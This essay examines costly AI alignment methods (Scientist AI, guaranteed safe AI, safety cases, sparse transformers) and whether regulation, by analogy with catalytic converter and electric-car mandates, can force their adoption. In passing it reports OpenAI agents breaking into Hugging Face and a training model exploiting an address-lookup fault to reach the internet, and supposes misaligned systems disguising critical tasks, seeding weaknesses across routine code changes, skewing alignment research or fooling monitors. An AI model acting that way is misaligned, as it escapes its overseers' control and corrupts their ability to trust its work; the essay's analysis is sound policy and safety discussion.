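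The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to develop the idea in a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple directed. One part was to support a general-purpose workflow for building such systems. In a November interview, ARIA (2025) said it had abandoned selecting a team for this part, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists that part as cancelled. Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser to the programme.

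ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now concentrates on tools for mathematical assurance and on using them in cybersecurity, a change ARIA attributes to the rapid advance of frontier AI. According to its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, ARIA is building an open-source toolkit to let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work, such as software that comes with a proof.

Proving that a program meets its specification is more manageable than the general version of guaranteed safe AI, because the rules of a programming language are much easier to write down than the rules of the world. It may also take less work as AI systems get better at writing proofs. But such a proof doesn't show that the AI system that wrote the program is aligned. The new tools would secure some of the places where a misaligned system could do damage, but the general version would still need to be developed.

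### An AI that predicts but doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, proposed a different design with other colleagues in 2025. He thinks much of the danger comes from building agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. His "Scientist AI" is instead meant to explain the world and answer questions about it, with no goals of its own. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to develop it.

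The Scientist AI design has two main parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to estimate the probability that a given statement is true. An ordinary language model learns to write what people would write or would like to read. A Scientist AI would instead treat the fact that somebody wrote a sentence as data to explain, without assuming that the sentence is true.

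Companies could use such a system by itself for scientific research, or as a guardrail on an ordinary agent. Before the agent acts, the guardrail estimates the chance of harm:

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory)

The sum includes every theory the system considers. Suppose one theory has a 90% probability and implies a 0.1% chance of harm, while another has a 10% probability and implies a 20% chance. The overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 2.1%. If the company blocks anything above 1%, it blocks this action. A system that used only the most probable theory would have estimated the chance of harm at 0.1% and allowed the action.

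If a Scientist AI replaced an agent, customers would lose the agent's ability to do things for them, and no amount of extra compute would make up for that. It would be easier to sell as a guardrail, but the developer would have to run a second system that understands the world about as well as the agent does and considers many theories for each action. The developer would also have to accept that the guardrail will block some harmless actions. The 2025 proposal doesn't quantify any of these drawbacks. It describes a research plan rather than a trained system that could be compared with a frontier model.

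It's also uncertain how long such a system would remain only a predictor. A user could ask which sequence of actions is most likely to bankrupt a company, then carry it out. A simple program that asks the question and executes each answer would make the predictor part of an agent. Whoever runs the system would therefore need to restrict what people can connect to it, however safe its design is.

### Safety cases before training continues

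The fourth candidate, making a safety case, is a procedure that a developer could combine with any of the others. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, draw on the long history of safety cases in safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

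A company might claim that continuing to train a model that runs its own code won't endanger anyone else's computers. It would need evidence that the model can't reach the internet, that a monitor would notice an attempt, and that staff could stop the training in time. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends dividing the arrangement into subsystems, such as an agent together with the classifier that monitors its outputs. The developer first shows that no subsystem is likely to cause a disaster by itself, then considers what several could do together.

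That last step matters because safeguards can fail together. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail about once in a million attempts. But if they run on the same server, and a server fault disables both once in 10,000 attempts, a joint failure is about 100 times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent.

OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases on 29 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, but not the model's later use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the recommendations, including cleaning up training data, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and automatically pausing a run after a serious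 alert. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines, which ask for written dissents and for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. But he doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He was also uneasy about relying on a list of things that might go wrong, since a developer can deal with everything on the list and still miss a problem it didn't think of.

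By November, OpenAI said it had begun to use safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the company's new processes and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases. Safety cases have progressed faster than any of the other candidates, although a company can introduce a process well before it meets the standard that the process is supposed to enforce.

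The safeguards such a case relies on can be expensive. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute it covered, though this varied widely between workloads. OpenAI had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

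These figures don't add up to the resources a safety case requires. They leave out the work of gathering evidence and of writing and reviewing the argument, and they include some safeguards OpenAI would have needed anyway. The amount of work also depends on how strict the reviewer is, so it can be adjusted, as with the methods in the previous section. A lenient reviewer might accept a document that takes a few weeks to write, while a strict one might find no argument good enough and stop the project.

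### How ready the four methods are

A ready method should meet four conditions. Researchers should have tried it on models near the frontier, since many methods work only on small ones. They should know its cost at least roughly, or nobody can say what a mandate would demand. An outsider should be able to check that a company is using it properly, and enough people should know how to apply it.

| Method | Results near frontier scale | Known cost | Check an outsider can run | People able to apply it |
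|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers | No, only small models | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Yes, for small released models | Few |
| Guaranteed safe AI | No | No estimate for a frontier system | Yes for the proof, much harder for the world model | Some for software, few for general AI |
| Scientist AI | Not in the 2025 proposal | No estimate in the 2025 proposal | In part, by testing its predictions | Few |
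| Safety cases | In use at OpenAI, in an early form | Only for some safeguards | Only with the company's cooperation | Some, mostly from other industries |

Weight-sparse transformers do surprisingly well on the third test. OpenAI released the models, the circuits and the code, so other researchers can repeat the experiments. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined one of these models and found that a substantial fraction of its surviving weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models. An inspector with access to a company's model could count the zeros in its weights within minutes, but would need much longer to decide whether the company had understood what the remaining weights do.

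Gao and colleagues took about one researcher-day to interpret each of three circuits, which they had picked for their apparent simplicity. If a frontier model had 100,000 behaviours worth checking and each took a day, checking them all would take one person about 430 years. If a law required this work today, there would almost immediately be too few qualified people to do it. Gao and colleagues expect that automated tools will have to do much of the work for larger models.

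Guaranteed safe AI has the best kind of check in principle, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. But the proof is the part least likely to be wrong. An inspector would also have to decide whether the world model leaves out something important, and there is no mechanical procedure for that. A Scientist AI has a similar weakness. Outsiders could check whether its probabilities are well calibrated by asking it thousands of questions with known answers, but they wouldn't have enough examples of AI catastrophes to test the predictions that matter most.

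For safety cases, the check depends on what the company lets outsiders see. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will assess its alignment work and safeguards from inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. He thinks OpenAI chose good assessors but is giving them less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. This is still a much better check than reading the company's own summary.

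Safety engineers are also in better supply here, since other industries have trained them for decades. Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at a centre in York that trains doctoral students in the safety of AI systems. But engineers from other industries lack a settled account of how a language model fails. Someone who has written a safety case for a reactor can recognise a gap in an argument, but may not know whether a model could fool the monitor.

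A method can be useful to a legislature without fully passing every test. But the most ambitious candidates fail the first test, which makes their other results less reliable. The cost per unit of compute, the amount of checking and the number of people required may all change with scale.

### Paying for development in advance

A company pays the performance tax of an expensive method only when it uses the method. If a law requires sparse models from 2030, the extra running costs begin then, and if no such law is passed, they never arise. But someone has to pay the development tax years earlier, without knowing whether there will be a mandate.

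More money can't always make up for a late start. Suppose a law gives developers 18 months to adopt a method that still needs four years of work. Extra staff might shorten some of the work, but new researchers take time to train, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished. If the method still wasn't ready by the deadline, the government would have to postpone the requirement, accept something weaker or stop the developers from proceeding. The deadline would be realistic if researchers had already done three of the four years of work when the law passed.

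Developers have little reason to pay for research on high-tax methods themselves. A company that works out how to apply such a method makes it easier for a government to require it, and competitors benefit from the research without paying for it. Public agencies and non-profits such as ARIA and LawZero can therefore do work that companies wouldn't fund. OpenAI's research on sparse models is a partial exception, perhaps because the company also learns about its ordinary models from it.

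The money may also be wasted if the models change. Leike warned in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that some of today's alignment techniques won't suit later models. Methods that read the chain of thought already seem to be less useful with GPT-6 Astra. Similarly, ARIA changed direction because AI had advanced faster than its original plan allowed for.

Suppose each new generation of models has a 30% chance of making a method obsolete, and any mandate would arrive after three generations. The chance that the method still works by then is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. If the chance of a suitable mandate is only 20%, the chance that anyone uses the method falls to about 7%. Developing it could still be a good investment if it would prevent a catastrophe, but it's a poor one if researchers could have spent the same money on something that companies would adopt next year.

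Some parts of a method stay useful longer than others. A circuit diagram of one model is useless for the next, but a tool that finds circuits may work for several generations of models. An engineer who has learned to look for gaps in a safety argument can probably apply that skill to systems not yet invented. Someone preparing for a distant mandate should therefore put more of the money into tools and training, and wait to adapt the method to a particular model until the mandate looks likely.

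### Using an expensive method only for critical tasks

A high-tax method may not need a mandate if companies can restrict it to a small part of their work. Suppose it costs 100 times as much as the ordinary system, and a company uses it for one task in 1,000. If all tasks would otherwise cost the same, the total becomes

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.099

times the original, an increase of 9.9%. At 1,000 times the cost, the increase would be 99.9%, so the company's bill would almost double.

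The most suitable methods add scrutiny to a capable system, such as having several different models, and then a person, examine a proposed action. Anthropic's classifiers, which start with a screen that uses little compute, already work on a similar principle. Weight-sparse transformers are a poor fit for now, because even a company willing to pay 1,000 times the normal price for one critical task couldn't buy a sparse model good enough to do it.

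The 9.9% figure also depends on critical tasks being as short as the others. If they take ten times as much compute as an ordinary task, which is plausible for something like a major change to a company's databases, the same policy raises total compute by about 98%.

The company also has to recognise the critical tasks. Suppose it has a million tasks, of which 1,000 are critical, and a detector that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The detector sends 950 critical tasks and 9,990 ordinary ones to the expensive system, so the bill more than doubles, mostly because of false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags only 0.1%, the bill rises by about 19%. In both cases 50 critical tasks don't get the extra protection, and these may be the ones that a misaligned system has disguised as ordinary.

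Restricting what a system can do is often easier than predicting what it will do. A hospital keeps its strongest drugs locked up, so it doesn't have to watch every nurse all day. Similarly, a company could give only the expensive system permission to change the monitoring software, move large sums of money or copy a model's weights. The ordinary system would have to request these actions, and the request would mark the task as critical.

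Using expensive methods only on critical tasks works less well when harm builds up over many ordinary tasks. An AI programmer could leave a slight weakness in each of 200 routine changes, none of which would justify an expensive check, and later use them together. Ordinary tasks can also carry much of the total risk because there are so many of them. Suppose each of the 1,000 critical tasks has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, and each of the 999,000 others has a one-in-a-billion chance. Each group then contributes about half the total risk, so a perfect method for the critical tasks would remove only about half of it.

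Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and did not monitor some training runs and other uses of models with tools. It has since extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Cheap detectors inspect every token and pass possible problems to more expensive investigators. This still saves money by using the investigators only on suspicious cases, but the overhead is about 20% rather than 1%.

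### Expensive systems for alignment research

A company might also accept a very large tax on alignment research. It knows which of its AI systems do this work, so it doesn't need a detector to identify them, and they don't have to compete for customers. OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead applies to compute used inside the company and is twice Leike's 10% figure for a competitive market. This fits his view that internal work can bear a higher tax, though a single decision made after a serious incident isn't strong evidence.

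In Leike's example, a 1,000% tax raises the cost of alignment research from 1% to 11% of a new model's development cost. The result depends heavily on the initial 1%. If the research would cost 10% before the tax, the same tax would raise it to 110%, more than the cost of developing the model. The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody yet knows how much research it will take to align a much more capable model.

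Even if the 1% is right, the compounding Leike warned about could soon make the research expensive. Suppose the research takes 11 times as much compute as it would without the tax, and this multiple doubles with each generation because each model is less efficient at aligning the next.

| Generation | Multiple of the untaxed research cost | Research bill as a share of the next model's development cost |
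|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11% |
| 2 | 22 | 22% |
| 3 | 44 | 44% |
| 4 | 88 | 88% |

By the fourth generation, the arrangement is no longer cheap. If competitors skip the research, the company has the same problem it would have had with an expensive product, but a few years later.

Leike also considered the case where researchers find a solution that works for every later model, so they pay for the discovery only once. The tax is then acceptable if the total cost is less than humanity could raise in time. If the research would cost $2 billion without a tax and people could raise $100 billion, they could afford a 1,000% tax, which brings the total to $22 billion, but not a 10,000% tax, which brings it to $202 billion. Leike thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable, depending on the numbers. This is the most favourable case for expensive methods, but it assumes that such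 a solution exists and that people would recognise it.

A company with enough money can also run out of time. If a safer research system needs 11 times as many chips, the company can buy or rent them and finish on the same day. But if the system has to reason for 11 times as long before each step, two months of work become 22. The company would then have to delay its next model by 20 months, which a competitor may make very hard, or train it without the research.

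In alignment research, unlike in a database migration, harm can also easily build up over ordinary tasks. A system that slightly favours the wrong conclusion in hundreds of experiments could persuade its developers that an unsafe model is safe, and no single experiment would look critical. The expensive system would therefore have to do, or at least check, most of the research, which is why Leike's calculation applies the tax to the whole research programme instead of 0.1% of it. Alignment research seems to be the best early use for a method like Scientist AI, if it turns out to be good enough at research. This would also give the method a real user before any mandate, and its developers would find out what it costs.

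## How regulation gets a costly method adopted

A law could bring even a very expensive method into ordinary products by making every competitor bear the same alignment tax. Whether it works depends on what it requires companies to do and how much of the engineering is already done when it takes effect.

### What each kind of rule needs

Suppose a government wants to stop AI agents from tampering with the systems that monitor them. It could require developers to use the best monitoring technique available. It could instead set an outcome, such as no more than one successful attempt in 10,000 tests, and let developers decide how to achieve it. Or it could set the limit at one in a million, which no developer can meet today, and give developers five years to reach it.

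A best-available rule needs a technique that somebody has already built. *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) points out that companies then have little incentive to improve on it, because nobody pays them for doing better than the rule requires. One exception is the rule that made US power stations install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from smoke. It led to innovations that made scrubbers cheaper, which shows that a mandate that imposes a tax can also lower it.

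An outcome rule needs a reliable test. Car regulators measure grams of pollutant per mile, and a manufacturer can use any technology that passes. In practice the choice may be narrower, because a regulator who bases the limit on one prototype can end up requiring that prototype's technology.

The one-in-a-million limit is a technology-forcing standard, a legal requirement that existing technology can't meet, or can't meet affordably, when the government sets it. Most such standards set an outcome, though a government can also order companies to perfect a particular technology. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) adds that the technology should already have worked in an experiment or a pilot. On this view, a government can use a standard to make engineers finish developing a technology but can't rely on it to produce a new invention.

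In the 1950s, Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles county supervisor, wanted to require emission controls on new cars, but the county's lawyers told him that any such rule would be void until a satisfactory device was on the market. Car makers could therefore avoid regulation by never selling one. A lawsuit later accused them of colluding to do roughly this. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, they settled it by accepting a ban on exchanging unpublished policy on pollution controls.

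A best-available rule for alignment could create the same incentive. If a developer perfects an expensive method, regulators can call it available and require it.

### The catalytic converter

In 1970, the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act without waiting for a finished device. The amendments required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 1975, and 90% less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Lee and colleagues give the limits as 3.4 grams per mile for carbon monoxide, 0.41 for hydrocarbons and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor in the Senate, said the law should follow from what public health required, even if industries had to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time".

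A catalytic converter passes exhaust over small amounts of platinum and similar metals, which help turn the pollutants into less harmful gases. A report for the U.S. Department of Transportation traces the later, three-way version back to research by car makers and chemical firms in the 1950s. According to a history on e-mc2.gr, converters still didn't work with leaded petrol in 1970, and nobody had tested them in freezing cold or extreme heat. Car makers could run the tests themselves, but they needed help with the fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered petrol stations to offer unleaded petrol from 1 January 1975.

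The car makers developed the technology while fighting the deadline. In *I Think I Can't, I Think I Can't…*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader complained that executives at General Motors, Ford and Chrysler were calling the 1975 standards impossible when two small Japanese companies, Honda and Toyo Kogyo (now Mazda), had already met them in EPA tests. Nader was campaigning against the big manufacturers, but test results like these make it hard to keep claiming that a standard is impossible. An outcome rule helps because any competitor can show that the target is achievable.

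The deadline still slipped by at least five years for every target. In 1973, regulators set weaker interim limits for 1975 models. Congress later moved the hydrocarbon target to 1980 and the other two to 1981, and relaxed the limit on nitrogen oxides to 1.0 gram per mile. Even so, cars changed quickly, according to the National Research Council's figures.

| Model year | No catalyst | Two-way catalyst | Three-way catalyst or fuel injection |
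|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 100% | – | – |
| 1975 | 16.7% | 80.7% | 2.4% |
| 1980 | 0% | 94.4% | 4.6% |
| 1981 | 0% | 31.0% | 69.0% |

Two-way catalysts remove hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and three-way catalysts also remove nitrogen oxides.

Before 1975, manufacturers reduced emissions mostly by adjusting the engine. Some adjustments made cars drive worse and use more fuel, which encouraged people to tamper with the emissions controls. Similarly, if an AI safeguard has a high performance tax, the engineers it slows down may look for ways around it.

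Companies also have to believe that the government will enforce the law. *Regulator credibility* (Kohler, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2008) describes heavy investment by General Motors and Ford, and cites a suggestion from *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (Gerard and Lave, 2005) that Chrysler may have held back because it didn't expect enforcement. Congress had left the EPA with limited options, and it's hard to imagine any government closing one of the country's largest car makers over a missed deadline. An AI law might be no more believable if its only real penalty was to shut down a leading company.

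*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) compares emission rules with car safety rules and argues that how a government implements a technology-forcing policy strongly affects whether the technology develops and spreads. Lee and colleagues examined patents for emission controls from 1970 to 1998 and concluded that the emission standards led to innovation. American companies also became more innovative relative to their foreign rivals, which is some evidence that a strict law need not weaken domestic industry.

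### California's electric cars

In 1990, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) tried to force a much larger change. Its rule required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2% of each large manufacturer's sales in the state in 1998, 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. Only battery-powered cars could meet the rule at the time, though it didn't name a technology.

CARB expected an electric car to cost about as much as an ordinary one by 2000, plus $1,350 for the batteries. It raised its estimate of the extra cost to $5,000–$10,000 in 1994 and to about $20,000 in 2000. The National Research Council calls the mandate a misjudgement of what the technology could do.

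A panel of battery experts reported in 1995 that even with no delays or setbacks, electric cars with advanced batteries couldn't be on sale before 2000 or 2001. In 1996 the California Air Resources Board (CARB) withdrew its zero-emission vehicle requirements for 1998 to 2002 and instead signed agreements with the seven manufacturers to put demonstration cars on the road. CARB's *Consumer Driven Electric Vehicle Introduction Adopted by ARB* gives the number of cars as up to 3,750, while the National Research Council says only that the agreements required more than 1,800. The Los Angeles Times (1996) compared the 3,750 with 60,000 zero-emission vehicles under the repealed rule.

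CARB also weakened the 2003 target. A second panel found in 2000 that suitable batteries would cost $9,500 to $13,000 each and give a car a range of only 70 to 100 miles. CARB let manufacturers meet a growing share of the quota with very clean petrol cars and hybrids. After car makers and dealers sued, a federal judge blocked the rule in 2002. Under the settlement, large manufacturers could meet much of their obligation by jointly producing about 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008. General Motors alone had spent an estimated $1 billion on zero-emission vehicles by then.

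The revisions themselves did some damage. CARB's staff complained in 2000 that the constant reviews made it hard for manufacturers and public agencies to plan. A company that expects a government to retreat may also decide that lobbying is a better investment than engineering.

Here are the two cases side by side.

| | Catalytic converter | California's electric cars |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the rule | 1970 | 1990 |
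| First deadline | 1975 | 1998 |
| Target | 90% less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide | 2% of sales, rising to 10% in 2003 |
| State of the technology | Worked, but not with leaded petrol | Worked, but with expensive, short-range batteries |
| Result at the deadline | Catalysts in over 80% of new cars, under weaker limits | No sales requirement |

In 2006, the National Research Council thought that electric cars were economically unviable, a judgment that no longer holds. Daniel Sperling, a transport researcher, argues in Davis Vanguard's *The Mandate Might Be Cancelled, but Net Zero Lives On* (2026) that the mandate made car makers build early prototypes and pushed governments to invest in battery research. The 2000 panel had already credited it with better batteries for hybrids. It's hard to say how much of today's electric car industry resulted from the mandate, because phones and laptops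 also created demand for better batteries. Even if the mandate deserves much of the credit, the benefits came long after its deadlines. Benefits that late would be little help if the deadline were for aligning a dangerous AI system.

### How much readiness explains

Readiness seems to explain a good part of the difference. Car makers had five years to finish the converter and eight to prepare the electric car, but the longer period wasn't enough because the remaining problem was harder. Engineers knew that converters needed unleaded petrol and more testing, but they didn't know how to make a battery with enough range at an acceptable price.

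The rest of California's 1990 programme is a useful check because the agency, the year and the manufacturers were the same. CARB also limited the average emissions of organic gases across each manufacturer's cars. For ordinary passenger cars, the limit fell from 0.250 grams per mile in 1994 to 0.062 in 2003, a cut of about 75%. Manufacturers said they couldn't meet these standards in time, and then did better than expected. They could improve cars they already sold and decide which models to clean up first. Their objections to these standards were wrong, but their objections to the other part of the programme were largely right, and in 1990 CARB had no easy way to tell which objections to believe.

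The size of the performance tax also mattered. Customers got roughly the same car as before with a converter, but an early electric car was much more expensive and needed charging after 100 miles. Anthropic's screening classifiers are more like the converter, since they are added to a product that works as before. Weight-sparse transformers are more like the electric car, because customers would have to accept a much less capable product.

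Slides from the National Academies list other conditions under which regulation leads to innovation: companies face real competition, they don't expect to get the rule overturned elsewhere, and enforcement is credible. The rule may also be part of a wider package of support. For example, the EPA sponsored research on scrubbers while the government was introducing strict limits on sulphur dioxide. This may be the closest precedent for developing a costly alignment method ahead of a mandate.

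### Where AI differs from cars

The biggest difference is that regulators can measure a car's emissions but have no comparable instrument for the chance that an AI system is only pretending to be aligned. They can put the car on a test rig and measure its exhaust. The car must also meet the limit at the end of its useful life, so manufacturers age the catalyst artificially before the test, and regulators later check cars that people have driven for years. If a car model fails, regulators can order a recall at the manufacturer's expense.

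For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars also met emissions limits only during tests. Volkswagen had programmed them to do so, and outsiders discovered this by measuring exhaust on the road. But an AI developer may be as deceived as the regulator, and the first failure outside a test may be the one everyone wanted to prevent.

Delay could also matter more for AI than for cars. The converter programme succeeded even though it met its targets at least five years late. People breathed dirtier air in the meantime, but each new generation of cars could still make the air cleaner. After a five-year delay in aligning very capable AI, alignment might no longer be possible.

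A car also pollutes mostly after it is sold, so a government can inspect it before sale. An AI system can cause harm during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A mandate that applies only at release would come too late to prevent such harm. The inspector would instead have to check research systems that change from week to week, inside a company that wants to keep them secret.

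### What AI laws require

No major AI law so far is technology-forcing. Most of them require developers to test their systems and report what they find.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The duty to reduce risk comes closest to an outcome rule, but the Act doesn't set a maximum for the remaining risk.

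The main US laws come from individual states. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, by Scott Alexander, describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which was then still a bill. Both focus on having the largest developers publish a safety policy and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Developers should tell the government about dangerous results, and they can't punish staff who report violations. SB 53 also requires developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

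At the federal level, the only commitment is voluntary. In September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company that ignores it faces embarrassment but no legal penalty.

None of these measures sets a maximum level of risk or requires a particular alignment method, so a developer could comply with all of them without using any high-tax method. But the measures could make a stricter law easier to write, since a legislature that wants to set a limit will need records of what developers tested and what went wrong.

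### Measures that are easy to demand

An official can check whether a company has published a safety policy much more easily than whether the policy makes anyone safer. Redwood Research therefore expects outside pressure to favour measures that people can understand and verify, even if they aren't the most efficient.

Suppose a better monitor removes 6 points of risk and reduces usefulness by 2%, but only the company's own engineers can tell whether it works. Requiring a senior manager to sign off every change to a model removes only 1 point of risk and reduces usefulness by 3%, but an inspector can check the signatures in an afternoon. Safety staff negotiating with their employer would ask for the monitor, but a legislature might well demand the signatures because they are easier to check.

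The distortion can arise without bad intentions. An outside assessor has to make arguments that seem reasonable to some audience, so they concentrate on aspects of safety that are easy to justify to that audience. The company then improves those aspects. Employees who care about safety but haven't thought much about it can have a similar effect, because the company will look for the cheapest way to satisfy them.

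A legislature could in principle limit the risk itself instead of choosing safety measures. For example, it could forbid a company to create more than a 1% chance of an AI takeover in any year. The company would then have a reason to find the most efficient way to meet the limit, and might adopt a high-tax method if no lower-tax method were enough.

Redwood's Buck Shlegeris thinks such a law is implausible. He expects companies to impose takeover risks of something like 10% or 20% a year, which would seem insane to most regulators. A government that believed those numbers would take much more drastic action than choosing which level of risk to allow, including international action. If a law does set a limit, he expects the companies' risk assessments to be wrong rather than the limit to be too generous.

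That argument depends on his high estimate of the risk. Someone who puts it at 0.1% a year could more easily imagine a government and a company agreeing on a limit of 0.05%. They would still have the measurement problem, because no test available today can distinguish a 0.1% risk from a 0.05% one.

If Shlegeris is right, a method intended for a mandate should still work when the company using it doesn't much care whether it works. This is one reason he has favoured AI control, which tries to keep a model from doing serious damage even if it is misaligned. He thinks outsiders can evaluate control more reliably than alignment. Researchers who prepare costly methods should perhaps spend less effort on lowering their alignment tax and more on making them checkable, since companies can avoid much of the tax by faking a method that is easy to fake.

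### When a weak rule lowers safety

A mandate can also apply to the wrong company. Many businesses adapt a model that another company built. For example, a medical software firm might turn a general-purpose model into an assistant for doctors. A government might regulate the developer, the specialist that adapts the model, or both. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find that a weak rule for the specialist alone can make the product less safe than no rule.

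In their model, the developer moves first and invests in performance and safety. The specialist then adds to both and sells the product, and the two companies share the revenue. In a simple version, their payoffs are

developer = ½(α₁ + β₁) − α₀² − β₀²

specialist = ½(α₁ + β₁) − (α₁ − α₀)² − (β₁ − β₀)²

Here α is performance and β is safety. A 0 marks the level the developer reaches, and a 1 marks the level of the finished product. Each company gets half the revenue, which grows with both performance and safety. The squared terms are costs, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Without a rule, each company stops after adding 0.25 of safety, because beyond that point more safety would cost more than it earns. The finished product therefore has a safety level of 0.5.

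Now suppose a law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.4, when the market already provides 0.5. Safety then falls to 0.4. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 regardless, so it can stop investing in safety and leave all the work to the specialist. The specialist does the minimum, because going beyond 0.4 on its own would cost more than it would earn. The developer loses 0.05 in revenue but saves 0.0625 in costs.

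Solving the model for some other rules gives the following results.

| Rule | Safety of the finished product | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| Developer must reach 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.353 | 0.450 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

A rule for the developer doesn't backfire, because the specialist still adds its usual 0.25. The last rule doubles safety and leaves both companies better off than without regulation. Each company benefits when the other invests more, but neither can trust the other to do it. The law requires both to invest more, and a mandate could similarly help developers who would all accept an alignment tax if their rivals did.

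Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires in every version of the model with squared costs like these, provided both companies would invest in performance and safety without regulation. Letting the companies negotiate how to share the revenue doesn't prevent this. But the rule has to be weak, demanding no more safety than the market would have provided anyway. If customers won't pay for a kind of safety, the market provides none of it, and a weak rule can't make things worse. This could easily be true of protection against catastrophes that mostly harm people other than the customers.

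The model also assumes that safety is one number the regulator can measure, and that the specialist's work can't make the product less safe. In reality, adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards, and a specialist can't add every kind of safety. A medical software firm can block dangerous advice about drugs, but it can't do much about an AI model that deceives its own developer. If the rule covered deception, the specialist might have to leave the market, and the developer would lose the revenue. The developer is more likely to get away with neglecting alignment if the rule tests only what the specialist can fix. This is a good reason to make the company that trains the AI model responsible for meeting any requirement to use a costly alignment method.

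### One per cent of the budget, or a slower company

Alexander estimates that the AI safety rules under discussion would add only 1–2% to the cost of training a model. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models, at about $5 million and $15 million. A large company pays higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million for it to do similar work itself. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the testing would add at most about a thousandth to that cost.

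People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, staffing and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1%. He added perhaps another 1% for the next likely demands, third-party audits and a way to verify where chips are. He concluded that a country with ten times its rival's compute would still have an effective lead of about 9.8 times.

Rohit Krishnan, an essayist, argued in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that a company can't keep safety work separate from the rest of its work. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of its 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but in his view it slows the business by far more than that. He accepted that the lawyers prevent enough trouble to be worth it. He also worried that talented young researchers would avoid companies with a lot of compliance work, although one reader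 replied that most of the researchers he knew wanted AI developers to take some care.

Alexander replied on Strange Loop Canon that his tenfold increase already covered this friction, and that Krishnan was therefore counting it twice. Krishnan accepted 1–2% as an insider's estimate of the extra cost. But he saw friction as a limit on how fast a company can move, and thought its effect could be much larger than any percentage of the budget.

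Alexander and Krishnan could both be right about different things. Suppose a team runs 24 experiments in a year, one after another, and a new rule adds a two-day review to each. The reviewers' salaries might be well under 1% of the budget, but the reviews take 48 days, so the year's work takes about 13% longer. If the team can start the next experiment during the review, it loses almost no time. The delay depends on how the company organises the work, and neither of them measured that.

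Another reader pointed out that leading companies already do most of what the rules would require. In that case the rules would add less than 1% to their costs, but they would also add less safety. Alexander's best argument may be that even modest rules could prevent a small disaster that would lead to much harsher rules. If the modest rules halve the chance of a near-term catastrophe, he thinks a 1% increase in costs is probably worth it.

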